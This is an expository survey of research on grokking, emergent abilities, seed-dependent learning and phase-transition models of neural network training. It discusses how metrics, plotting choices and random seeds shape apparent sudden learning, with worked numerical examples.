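On a graph, grokking looks much like an emergent ability, because accuracy stays near chance and then climbs steeply. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, compares both to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post doesn't conclude that every sudden improvement is a mirage, mainly because many real tasks require several steps to go right at once. That reason doesn't apply to modular arithmetic, where the answer is a single token.

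Grokking is delayed as well as sharp, and the hurdle leaves out the delay. Test accuracy rises steeply, but only long after training accuracy is near perfect. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) marks when training and validation accuracy each leave zero and reach 100%. The delay can then be measured from full training accuracy to the first success on new examples, and the late rise from that success to full validation accuracy. People often measure from full training accuracy to full validation accuracy, which combines the delay with the rise. In one modular addition run, training accuracy reached 100% before step 300 and validation accuracy did so at about step 7,000.

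Loss can fall sharply without a delay between training and test improvement. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the addition table, the delay disappeared, but training and test loss still fell sharply together. On ordinary five-digit addition, a network that got new numbers at every step also showed sudden drops with no delay, while one trained on only 700 fixed examples showed both a sharp drop and a delay. Loss is a continuous measure, so an accuracy threshold can't have created these drops.

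### How much of the sharpness comes from the plot

Exact-match scoring makes long answers look harder than they are, but this can't matter when the answer is one token. Accuracy still has a threshold, though, because an answer counts as right only if it gets more probability than every other answer. Suppose a network divides its probability between the right answer and one wrong answer:

| Probability of the right answer | Probability of the wrong answer | Loss | Accuracy |
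|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

The right answer's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.45 while accuracy stays at 0%. A small further increase in probability then raises accuracy to 100%.

This is only one test question, and a test set contains thousands. Accuracy rises steeply only if most of them cross the threshold at about the same time; otherwise it rises gradually. Simultaneous crossing is plausible in modular addition because the same circuit answers every question. Nanda and colleagues found that the final network's score for a candidate answer depends almost entirely on how far that answer is from the correct sum. Strengthening the circuit therefore helps on all of the roughly 8,900 test pairs by a similar amount.

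The time axis can affect how sudden the late rise looks even more than the metric does. In Power and colleagues' division run, the delay lasted from about step 1,000 to step 100,000, and the late rise from there to nearly step one million. They plotted this on a logarithmic axis. If such an axis runs from one step to one million, the late rise fills only the last sixth of it. On a linear axis, it would fill about 90%.

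| Way of plotting the division run | Late rise | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy, logarithmic time | Looks sudden | Fills a third of the axis |
| Test accuracy, ordinary time | Takes about 900,000 steps and looks gradual | About 99,000 steps, a tenth of the axis |
| Log accuracy | Going from 1% to 2% takes as much height as going from 50% to 100%, so early gains show up | Still there, with a small early bump |
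| Test loss | A descent from a high peak | Still there, and test loss gets worse for most of it |

Generalisation in the most famous example of grokking is therefore clearly delayed but not very sudden. In the main addition run of Nanda and colleagues, however, test loss changed little for 8,000 epochs and then fell between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000, so the drop looks fairly steep on a linear axis too.

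### Why rescoring the answers does not remove the delay

The training and test curves use the same metric, so a strict metric alone can't explain why the test curve rises so much later. Switching to a continuous metric doesn't close the gap either. When Schaeffer and colleagues regraded language models' answers with partial credit, they found improvement that accuracy had not shown, but in the division run, test loss got worse for most of the delay.

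A continuous metric can also fail to show gradual progress. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports grokking in Recursive Feature Machines, which repeatedly fit a model to the data and then give more weight to the input directions that affect its predictions most. They are not neural networks and don't learn by gradient descent. On modular arithmetic, the training loss was exactly zero throughout and the test loss stayed constant in the early iterations, even though the machine's features were gradually taking on the structure the task needs.

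The shared metric doesn't settle the matter completely, because a threshold can turn a difference in loss into a difference in time. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, show this with a linear student model that learns to copy a linear teacher. They count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a small cut-off *ε*. Accuracy then depends only on the loss *L*:

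accuracy = erf(√(*ε* / 2*L*)),

where erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve. Accuracy is about 8% when the loss is 100 times the cut-off, 68% when the two are equal, and 95% when the loss is a quarter of the cut-off.

Training follows the gradient of the training loss, so the test loss lags behind. If *λ* is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, and *λ* is below one, then late in training

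test loss ≈ training loss / (1 − √*λ*)².

With *λ* = 0.9, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss. Both fall exponentially at the same rate, so the test loss reaches the cut-off later. For a very small cut-off and a learning rate *η*, the number of steps between the two crossings is about

ln(1 / (1 − √*λ*)) / (2*η*(1 − √*λ*)²).

At a learning rate of 0.01, this gives about 41 steps when *λ* = 0.1 and about 56,000 when *λ* = 0.9. The way the student learns doesn't change when its test accuracy jumps. Levi and colleagues call grokking in this setting "an artifact of the definition of accuracy", and they say the same of an earlier teacher–student example in *Omnigrok*.

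This means that a late jump in test accuracy isn't enough to show that a model first memorised and then found a rule. But the explanation doesn't carry over to the division run, where the test loss rises for tens of thousands of steps instead of falling from the start as it does in the linear model. Even in the linear model, plotting loss instead of accuracy would remove the flat stretch and the jump but not the delay, because the test loss would still take much longer than the training loss to reach any given low level.

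### Longer delays with gentler rises

People tend to treat a long delay and a steep jump as two signs of strong grokking. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, measured them separately by fitting the same S-shaped curve to training and test accuracy:

accuracy = *a* erf(*s*(*t* − *t*\*)) + *b*.

Here *t*\* is the midpoint of the rise, *s* is its steepness, and *a* and *b* set the starting and final accuracy. The relative delay is the test midpoint divided by the training midpoint, minus one. The relative sharpness is the test curve's steepness divided by the training curve's. If training accuracy is halfway up at step 1,000 and test accuracy at step 10,000, the relative delay is 9, whatever the shape of the jump. Fitting a whole curve is also less sensitive to noise than recording when accuracy first passes a threshold.

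They applied this to Levi's linear model and to a two-layer network trained to tell whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Adding irrelevant random bits to the network's input lengthened the delay. In both settings, the late rise became less sharp as the delay grew, whether they measured its steepness relative to the training curve or on its own.

The logarithmic time axis helps explain why grokking looks so abrupt. On that axis, a rise that comes ten times later and takes ten times as long looks just as steep.

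The evidence is limited to these two settings, and the method needs an S-shaped training curve, which is a problem when training accuracy jumps almost immediately. The linear results are also puzzling, because the reported settings have slightly more input dimensions than training examples, and Levi's analysis implies that the test loss then never gets close to zero. The parity network is therefore the better evidence. Miller and colleagues suggest that when the network's solution forms late, a slow pressure towards simpler solutions drives most of the remaining improvement. They acknowledge that this can't explain the linear model, which has no such pressure.

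### Tracking the circuit during the plateau

Nanda and colleagues looked for progress that neither accuracy nor test loss showed. They first worked out how the finished network added numbers, then checked how much of that method was present earlier in training. The finished network scores each candidate answer *c* roughly as

score of *c* = sum over *k* of *α*ₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113),

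where *α*ₖ is the strength of each wave, and *k* takes five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are its key frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is the correct answer. A single frequency would leave near-ties, since an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998 at frequency 14. But the same answer gets −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the waves together makes the correct answer stand out.

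From this they built two progress measures. They used a Fourier transform to split the network's scores over the whole table into waves, removed some of the waves, and calculated the loss from the rest:

- **Restricted loss** keeps the constant term and the waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies, and removes everything else. It is low if the addition circuit would give the right answers on its own.
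- **Excluded loss** removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else, using only the training pairs. Memorised answers should spread over many frequencies and mostly survive this. The excluded loss is therefore low if the network can still rely on memorisation.

The two measures revealed three stages:

| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
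| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat and high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually switches from memorised answers to the addition circuit, even on the training pairs. The training loss doesn't reveal this switch because both methods get those pairs right. Accuracy on new pairs doesn't improve yet because the remaining memorisation still distorts the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy improved earlier than it did for the full network. Part of the output already favoured the right answer, but the rest outweighed it.

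Four more runs with different seeds went through the same stages. All five finished memorising around epoch 1,400, but the later stages came at different times.

The main limitation is that both measures depend on the finished circuit. The key frequencies came from the final network and differ between seeds, so nobody could have calculated the restricted loss in this form during the run. Using the end point to define a measure also makes gradual progress easier to find, because such a measure often approaches its final value along the way. A comparison run without weight decay helps with this second problem, since the excluded loss didn't rise and the network didn't grok.

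Nanda and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't need the final frequencies. It takes the highest excluded loss across the 56 possible frequencies. This gave broadly similar curves, but it still requires knowing that the network adds by using waves. Neither version predicts when test performance will jump, which Nanda and colleagues leave as an open problem.

### What gradual progress concedes to the critique

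The metric critique is partly right about grokking. The accuracy curve makes the network appear to learn the addition rule more suddenly than it does.

However, restricted loss differs from token edit distance, which might simply be a fairer way of grading because it gives partial credit for the answers a model actually produces. Restricted loss grades the answers a network would produce with most of the waves removed from its output, and the real network is still failing the test while restricted loss improves. The smooth curve also shows a new mechanism growing, which is evidence against the view that nothing new develops inside the network.

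Some of the internal changes are fairly sudden too. Nanda and colleagues found that the concentration of the weights in a few frequencies rose slowly during the first two stages and then quickly during cleanup, when the sum of squared weights also dropped sharply. Neither measure uses an accuracy threshold, so at least some of the sharpness is real.

The delay in grokking can disappear when the metric measures the network's features instead of its accuracy. Chou and colleagues compared how training and test curves changed over time, using settings that made training more or less lazy. As training became lazier, changes in training and test accuracy became less correlated and eventually negatively correlated, and the same happened with loss. But on measures of the network's features, the training and test curves stayed closely matched. The delay in accuracy was still real, because the network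 was giving wrong answers on new examples, but the result suggests that the features were improving for training and test examples alike.

### Metrics that hide change

Metrics can also make a network look more settled, or its learning smoother, than it is. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on new examples of five-digit addition, each of the six output tokens had its own sudden drop in loss. One drop, around step 270, did not show in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of an earlier one.

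Accuracy has a similar problem at the top of its range, since it can't show any further change once it reaches 100%. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked a network's embedding, the numbers it uses to represent each input symbol, well past that point. The measure was effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions the embedding uses. If *q*ᵢ is the share of the embedding's squared singular values that belongs to direction *i*, then

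effective rank = exp(−sum of *q*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ).

An embedding spread evenly over ten directions has an effective rank of 10, and one confined to a single direction has a rank of 1.

Truong trained two-layer networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the overall size of the weights at a different level in each setting. When test accuracy first reached 90%, effective rank was typically three to five times its final value. In one pair of settings for addition, the embeddings had almost the same rank at that point, 46 and 48, but ended at about 42 and 12, a difference that earlier measurements alone would not have shown.

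Compression also came later than the rise in accuracy. The median lag was about 18,000 steps on addition and 17,000 on multiplication, roughly as long as the networks had taken to generalise. Truong presents this as a correction to earlier work by Yunis and others, who reported that networks find low-rank solutions at the same time as test loss drops. The lag depends on how close the rank must be to its final value to count as compressed, but it was always at least 10,000 steps.

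The size of the effect depends on the architecture. In a transformer trained until its rank settled, the rank at the jump was only 1.3–1.5 times its final value. A smaller experiment suggests that one reason for the difference is layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a network's internal activity. Without it, a transformer had completed 87% of its compression by the time it generalised, but when Truong added it, the figure was only 25%. Both figures come from a few seeds, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact values. They are also consistent with the results of Nanda and colleagues, whose transformer had no layer normalisation and whose weights became concentrated in a few frequencies while test loss was dropping.

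Different internal measures can change at different times in the same kind of task. Truong cites a study of modular addition in which a Fourier-based measure reached its final level about 1,700 steps before the jump, while effective rank settled long after it. Whether "the representation" changed before or after grokking therefore depends on which property a researcher measures.

A network may still change after a long plateau following the jump. In some networks with weak weight decay, the effective rank levelled off at about 22 after they generalised. Much later, the overall size of the weights roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4.

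## Why the same ability appears in some training runs and not in others

Graphs of emergent abilities usually show one training run per model size, because large models are too expensive to train repeatedly. A jump between two sizes could therefore come from the extra parameters or from the random seed. Researchers who compared many copies of the same model, trained with different seeds, found that the seed matters a great deal. Some copies acquire an ability and others don't, and those that do often acquire it suddenly.

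### Two clusters of runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 copies of each network size, changing only the random seed. At many sizes, the copies formed two clusters, one that could add 40-digit numbers and one that mostly couldn't.

As the networks got larger, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high. Average accuracy rose more gradually. The share of copies that scored above 20% also rose more gradually, with one exception.

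Suppose that a failed run scores 0% and a successful one scores 90%, and that 20% of runs succeed at one size and 80% at the next. The average score rises from 18% to 72%. With only one run per size, the graph shows one of four things:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 64% | A jump from 0% to 90% |
| Fails | Fails | 16% | No ability at either size |
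| Succeeds | Succeeds | 16% | An ability that both sizes have |
| Succeeds | Fails | 4% | A larger model that does worse |

If we add three sizes in between, with success rates of 35%, 50% and 65%, the average score rises by 13.5 points from each size to the next, but every run still scores either 0% or 90%. With only one run per size, the resulting curve has a single clean jump 42% of the time and falls at least once 55% of the time.

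Zhao and colleagues found similar variation between seeds on a counting task, where the network lists every number between two others. By choosing among 250 seeds, they could produce a scaling curve that was nearly straight or one that jumped. Average accuracy fell and then rose as networks got wider. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

Some networks are also too small to learn an ability in any run. One-layer networks never learned to count further than they had in training, however wide they were. In the addition experiments that varied depth, the shallowest networks to succeed had three layers. Zhao and colleagues use "minimum capacity" for the smallest size at which any run succeeds. Most runs succeed only at larger sizes, so a graph with one run per size will often put the threshold too high.

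### Clusters under a continuous score

Exact-match accuracy on a 40-digit sum is just the kind of strict metric that can make smooth improvement look sudden. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous error score:

error = average over test answers of the largest value of −ln *p*ᵢ.

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct *i*th token, given the correct tokens before it. The score uses the largest loss in each answer because one wrong token makes the answer fail an exact match. An average over tokens would hide such errors. If 40 tokens each get a probability of 0.99 and one gets 0.01, the average loss is only 0.12, but the largest is 4.6.

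If the pass mark alone had created the two clusters, they should merge when the runs are plotted by largest loss. For example, suppose the largest losses were spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.2. Exact match might divide the runs into passes and fails at around 0.7, where the right token has a probability of one half, but a plot of the losses would show no gap. In the addition experiment, the runs still formed two clusters when plotted by largest loss, so the networks themselves must fall into two groups.

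Zhao and colleagues also plotted the lowest probability given to any correct token, which is weaker evidence for two distinct groups of runs. Losses of 5 and 10 are far apart, but they correspond to probabilities of 0.7% and 0.005%, which look almost the same on a plot, so a wide range of failures can appear as one cluster. On the counting task, the failed runs were more spread out in loss, so the case for two groups is weaker there.

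### The same pattern in language tasks

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomized the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer, then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU exam questions.

When exam questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most of the 80 copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at or above 25%, the level of guessing. Above 20%, all the copies scored around 25% or higher. The larger model reliably reached that level when exam questions made up 10% of the mixture. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked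 distribution (*p* < 0.001). Ordinary training loss in the same runs, however, had a smooth, single-peaked distribution.

This shows that an average over all text can hide large differences between runs. But it is limited evidence about emergence, because most of each model was already pretrained and the ability that varied was largely the ability to answer in the right format.

In one grammar experiment, networks trained from scratch learned to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that can't swim can run", the correct rule gives "Can the dog that can't swim run?", and the wrong rule gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?" On sentences like this, where the rules give different questions, three-layer networks scored around 70%. Most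 six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

The average can also change abruptly. When Zhao and colleagues increased the share of training sentences that favoured the main-verb rule, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80% at a share of 10%. The seeds still fell into two clusters at that point, which the average hid.

### Random timing in language models

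Zhao and colleagues mostly compared finished models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined checkpoints saved during training to find out when an ability appears. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size.

One task showed the model a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this by the end of training, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The ability appeared at widely different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models. In one run of a 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the right token stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 between two checkpoints. This probability is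 continuous, so the jump can't be explained by scoring answers as pass or fail.

"Abrupt" here means that the change happened within a span of 1,000 steps out of 143,000. At about two million tokens per step, that span still covers about two billion tokens, and we can't tell from the checkpoints how quickly the change happened within it.

The researchers attribute the differences in timing to the models' starting weights. But van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine of the ten runs at each size for *PolyPythias*, and they changed both the starting weights and the way the text was divided into batches, so either could have affected the timing.

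Other abilities appear at more consistent times across runs. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six training setups with two more seeds each and found that induction heads formed at nearly the same time across seeds. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* also reports that sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens were surprisingly consistent between runs, and that more frequent tokens varied less. This may be because common patterns give a strong enough learning signal that chance matters less.

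Average scores on benchmarks with many questions can hide the remaining differences between runs, because two models can have the same score while getting different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues found similar average accuracy across seeds, with only two outliers among their 50 runs. But at the end of training, agreement between runs on individual science questions was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

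### Transplanting attention into an earlier checkpoint

To find out what changed when the ability appeared, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had it with the one just before. An attention head's output is

*SV*,

where *S* is the attention pattern and *V* holds the information at each position. The researchers replaced *S* in the earlier model with the pattern from the later one and left *V* alone. They did this one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much the right answer's probability rose. They excluded heads that had merely come to put more attention on the first token at every position.

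Transplanting the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the improvement. On the repetition task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, as in an induction circuit. Transplants also worked on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people had received something.

So the earlier model could already use the information once its attention pointed to the right place. This extends Gopalani and Hu's finding about attention on algorithmic tasks to models trained on natural text. But the transplant went back only one checkpoint, so it doesn't show that the rest of the model had been ready for long. The researchers also chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt they tested them on, which probably exaggerates their combined effect.

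Another limitation is that each task used a single example. Different examples of the same task became solvable at different times, so the date for one example isn't the date at which the model acquired the whole ability. In seven of the 410-million-parameter runs, Baherwani and colleagues compared the top 16 heads for different copying examples. Two examples shared about six of these heads on average, well above chance, but in one run they shared only two. The model seems to reuse some heads across examples while learning separately when to apply them.

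### Tasks with a known attention pattern

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built two artificial tasks that each have one. In the linear-map task, a network receives 16 random bits and outputs 16 more. Each output bit depends on whether an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and the set of three differs for each output bit.

The loss fell in steps as the network learned one output at a time. In the step the researchers examined, two attention heads switched from spreading their attention widely to focusing on the right inputs. Networks trained with other random seeds learned the outputs in a different order. Every training example contains all 16 outputs, so differences in how often they appear can't explain the order.

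There are 560 possible sets of three relevant inputs and 12,870 possible sets of eight. With eight, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task in under 1,000 steps when the researchers biased its attention towards the right inputs. Barak's group found that networks learning sparse parity follow a weak gradient signal instead of trying sets at random, so the researchers' description of training as a search over attention patterns is loose.

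In the cellular-automaton task, the network must learn a simple attention pattern that is hard to find in a long sequence. Each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before, according to one of 256 lookup tables, and the network must infer which table applies. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, it plateaued and then dropped suddenly, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing attention towards the relevant cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every row length. The number of lookup tables hardly affected the plateau.

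More attention heads helped on both tasks, provided each head was large enough. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a blog post on the same research, compares heads to lottery tickets. If each of *H* heads independently had a probability *q* of finding the pattern by the end of training, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − (1 − *q*)^*H*.

With *q* = 5%, the chance that at least one head finds the pattern is 34% for 8 heads and 81% for 32. Success would become gradually more likely with size, even though each run either found the pattern or didn't. Real heads aren't independent, however, and copying needs two of them to learn complementary patterns. Larger Pythia models also differ from smaller ones in more than their number of heads, so the lottery is a plausible but unproven explanation for why the larger models learn earlier.

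### Many small jumps in a smooth loss curve

The quantisation model reconciles the abrupt learning of individual skills with a smooth overall loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, derive the smooth curve by assuming that a model learns the most useful skills first, and that the *k*th skill matters for a share of the text proportional to

1 / *k*^(*α*+1).

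Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss from *b* to *a* wherever that skill matters. After the model has learned *n* skills, its average loss is

*a* + (*b* − *a*) × (share of text that needs an unlearned skill).

For large *n*, that share is roughly proportional to *n*^(−*α*). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to model size, so the loss follows a smooth power law.

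In the Pythia models, *α* was about 0.083. If the theory is right, the most common skill matters for about 8% of tokens and the thousandth for only one in 22,000. A model could learn the thousandth skill in a single step without any visible change in its average loss.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on 500 sparse-parity tasks at once, some much more common than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss across tasks fell smoothly. Each task also had a rough network size below which networks didn't learn it. The theory was less accurate about timing. It predicts that a task ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn, but in practice it took about 6.5 times as long. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the theory usually underestimates how steeply loss falls with training steps.

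The theory is harder to test in language models. As models grew, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most tokens it improved gradually over several sizes. Both patterns fit the theory, which attributes a sharp drop to one skill and gradual improvement to many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that some sharp drops could be noise because they had only one run per size.

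Zhao's results show that the average loss can fall smoothly even if each run either has the skill or lacks it. The proposed test, which uses more seeds to check whether the average falls smoothly, is therefore not enough, and researchers would have to look at how the individual runs are distributed. The theory should also allow the learning order to vary between runs, because models of the same size learned the same ability at different times. Frequency may determine the typical order, and the seed may shift it in each run.

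Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, give more direct evidence of hidden jumps. They split changes in loss along different directions in the space of the model's weights and grouped examples whose loss changed together. On arithmetic and English text, this revealed breakthroughs that the overall loss curve didn't show.

### Emergence as abrupt learning with a deadline

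When models learn an ability abruptly but at random times, the ability can seem to emerge with scale. Every Pythia run stops after 143,000 steps. If larger models tend to learn the ability earlier, more of them will have it by then. A graph of the finished models can then show the ability appearing between two sizes, although the sudden change happened during training. A smaller model without the ability may only have needed more steps.

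This predicts that longer training would give the ability to more of the small models. Longer training won't work for every ability, because some networks lack the capacity to learn it. Others, such as the grammar networks that consistently moved the wrong verb, may be stuck with a different solution.

An ability that appears late in this way isn't an example of grokking. The Pythia models saw about 300 billion tokens of varied text, and their training loss was still well above zero when the abilities appeared. Before then, they lacked an attention pattern that would have helped on training text as well as new text. Their sudden learning also didn't depend on added material to memorise, unlike in Huang's experiment with random answers. Baherwani and colleagues also treat this kind of late learning as distinct from grokking.

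It is harder to decide whether the grammar task is an example of grokking. A network can get its training examples right and still score 0% on sentences that separate the two rules, so a later switch to the correct rule would produce a curve much like grokking's. Shikhar Murty and others used the term "grokking" for learning hierarchical grammar in a 2023 paper. But a network that has learned the wrong rule can still handle new sentences where both rules agree, whereas one that has only memorised part of an addition table fails on new pairs.

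## Phase transitions in physics and the models that apply them to learning

"Phase transition" has a stricter meaning in physics than in most papers on grokking and emergence, and a few groups have built models of learning simple enough to compare with that meaning. Grokking is a phase transition in some of these models but not in others, partly because some describe networks at the end of training and others describe the course of a single run.

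### What makes a change a phase transition

A phase is a regime in which a large system behaves in one stable way, as water does when liquid or frozen. An experimenter moves the system between phases by varying a control parameter, such as temperature. An order parameter is a quantity near zero in one phase and clearly nonzero in the other. For iron, the order parameter is the magnetisation, which appears when the metal cools below about 770 °C.

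A steep change isn't enough. The order parameter has to jump or bend sharply at one exact value of the control parameter, and strictly speaking this happens only as the system grows without limit. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, explain why. Suppose the probability of finding the order parameter at a value *m* is proportional to

e^(−*Λ S*(*m*)),

where *Λ* grows with the size of the system and *S* is a smooth function called the action. In a small system, *m* varies widely. In a very large one, almost all the probability sits at the lowest point of *S*. The action changes smoothly with the control parameter, but its lowest point can move abruptly.

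For a neural network, *Λ* might grow with the width or the number of inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that grokking experiments usually have no such limit built in, so a steep test curve from one network can't establish a transition. The book also recommends an order parameter other than the metric being explained. For modular addition, the strength of the network's wave-like features would be a better choice than test accuracy.

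### Landau's example of a continuous transition

The standard example comes from the physicist Lev Landau:

*S*(*m*) = *r m*²/2 + *u m*⁴/4, with *u* > 0.

The control parameter is *r*. The slope of this curve is *rm* + *um*³, which is zero at *m* = 0 and, if *r* is negative, also at *m* = ±√(−*r*/*u*). When *r* is positive, the curve's only minimum is at *m* = 0. When *r* is negative, *m* = 0 becomes a local maximum between two equally deep minima, and the system settles in one of them.

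With *u* = 1 and *Λ* = 1,000, the order parameter behaves as follows:

| *r* | Size of *m* at the lowest point | Typical fluctuation around it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.02 |

This is a second-order, or continuous, transition. The order parameter grows from zero without a jump, but steeply at first. Lowering *r* from 0 to −0.01 moves the lowest point to 0.1. The bowl also flattens as *r* approaches zero, so the fluctuations grow. An observer could use the growing fluctuations as a warning that the transition is near.

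### Jumps, coexistence and hysteresis

A first-order transition needs an action with competing valleys, such as

*S*(*m*) = *r m*²/2 − *m*⁴ + *m*⁶/2.

For *r* between 0 and 4/3, this curve has a valley at zero and one on each side, with barriers between them. All three are equally deep at *r* = 1, where the outer two lie at *m* = ±1. As *r* falls past 1, the lowest point jumps from 0 to the outer valleys. At *r* = 0.98, the outer valleys are deeper than the inner one by about 0.01. This makes each outer state 2.7 times as probable as the inner one if *Λ* is 100, but 22,000 times as probable if *Λ* is 1,000. The jump therefore becomes sharper as the system grows.

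A system can also stay in a valley after another has become deeper. If *r* falls slowly from 2 and the fluctuations are too weak to carry the system over a barrier, *m* stays at 0 until that valley disappears at *r* = 0. If *r* then rises, *m* stays nonzero until *r* = 4/3. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. A state that persists although a deeper valley exists is called metastable, and water that stays liquid below 0 °C is an everyday example.

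Some rapid changes stay smooth no matter how large the system gets. Physicists call these crossovers, and in a small experiment they can look just like phase transitions.

### End states and training time

The theory so far describes the state a system settles into when the control parameter is held fixed. The equivalent for neural networks is to compare fully trained networks that had different amounts of data or regularisation. A grokking curve instead tracks one network during training, with those settings held fixed.

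Landau's example shows that neither kind of sudden change implies the other. Suppose *m* moves downhill on *S* at a speed equal to the slope. With *r* = −1, *u* = 1 and a starting value of one millionth, *m* takes 11.5 units of time to reach 0.1 but only 3 more to reach 0.9. A graph of *m* against time shows a long plateau and then a quick rise, although *r* is constant. If *m* starts at 2 instead, it declines smoothly to 0 when *r* = 1 and to 1 when *r* = −1, and these two end states belong to different phases.

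Many papers on learning blur this distinction. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) notes that a network's behavior often changes with training time in a similar way to how it changes with dataset size. This is most plausible when every training step uses new examples, because training longer then means training on more data. Grokking experiments reuse a small fixed dataset, so the comparison is weakest there.

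### A first-order transition in two-layer networks

Rubin's group assumes that a network is trained with noisy gradient descent until the distribution of its weights stops changing, and studies how that final distribution depends on the amount of data, the noise level and the network's width.

In their first model, the correct output depends on a single direction in the input, through a linear part and a smaller cubic part. The order parameter is the overlap between one hidden neuron's weights and that direction. The control parameter, which they call the effective interaction, is

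*n*² *σ*ₐ² / (*σ*⁴ *d N*).

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* the number of inputs, *N* the number of hidden neurons and *σ*² the noise. The variance of each readout weight before the network sees any data is *σ*ₐ²/*N*. Doubling *n* quadruples the effective interaction, and doubling *N* halves it.

Below a value of about 30, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. At that value, two more valleys, at overlaps near 1 and −1, become as deep as the one at zero. The neurons don't all switch together, because each one that lines up with the useful direction reduces the network's error, which weakens the pressure on the others to line up. Specialised and unspecialised neurons therefore coexist over a range of settings, as droplets and vapour do during condensation. Beyond that range, all the neurons specialise.

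Rubin and colleagues checked this on ensembles of 200 networks, starting with 700 hidden neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. As they increased the width, number of inputs and dataset size together, the networks' learning of the cubic part changed more sharply with the noise, around *σ*² = 0.18. This is better evidence of a phase transition than a single steep curve, because a transition should sharpen with size.

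The second model covers addition modulo the prime 401. They solved the theory's equations numerically instead of training networks, and added an unusual penalty on the sixth power of the weights to keep the mathematics manageable. The error shrank by about 30% across the range in which the two kinds of neuron coexist.

The main difficulty is that the theory replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs, and the modular addition model trains on the entire addition table. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation removes the generalisation effects associated with grokking. They report that the same changes in the neurons occur with finite datasets, where training and test performance differ. But they derived only a first-order transition in what the neurons represent, not the delay between fitting the training data and generalising.

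### Copy heads with linear and softmax attention

Lavie and colleagues use a similar theory to study attention. Their network has a single attention head and must output the previous token at each position, which is the first step in an induction head. The control parameter is the number of training sequences. One order parameter measures how strongly the head attends to all positions equally, and another how strongly it attends to the previous token.

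With linear attention, which leaves out softmax, the first of the two order parameters grows continuously from zero above a threshold, as in Landau's example. The attention head had no effect in networks trained on 20 sequences and attended to all positions equally in networks trained on 100. As the number of sequences rose from about 300, attention shifted gradually to the previous token, and by 800 the copying pattern was sharp. This later shift is a crossover because no symmetry is left to break. The action stays the same if both order parameters change sign, but the system has already chosen a sign at the first transition.

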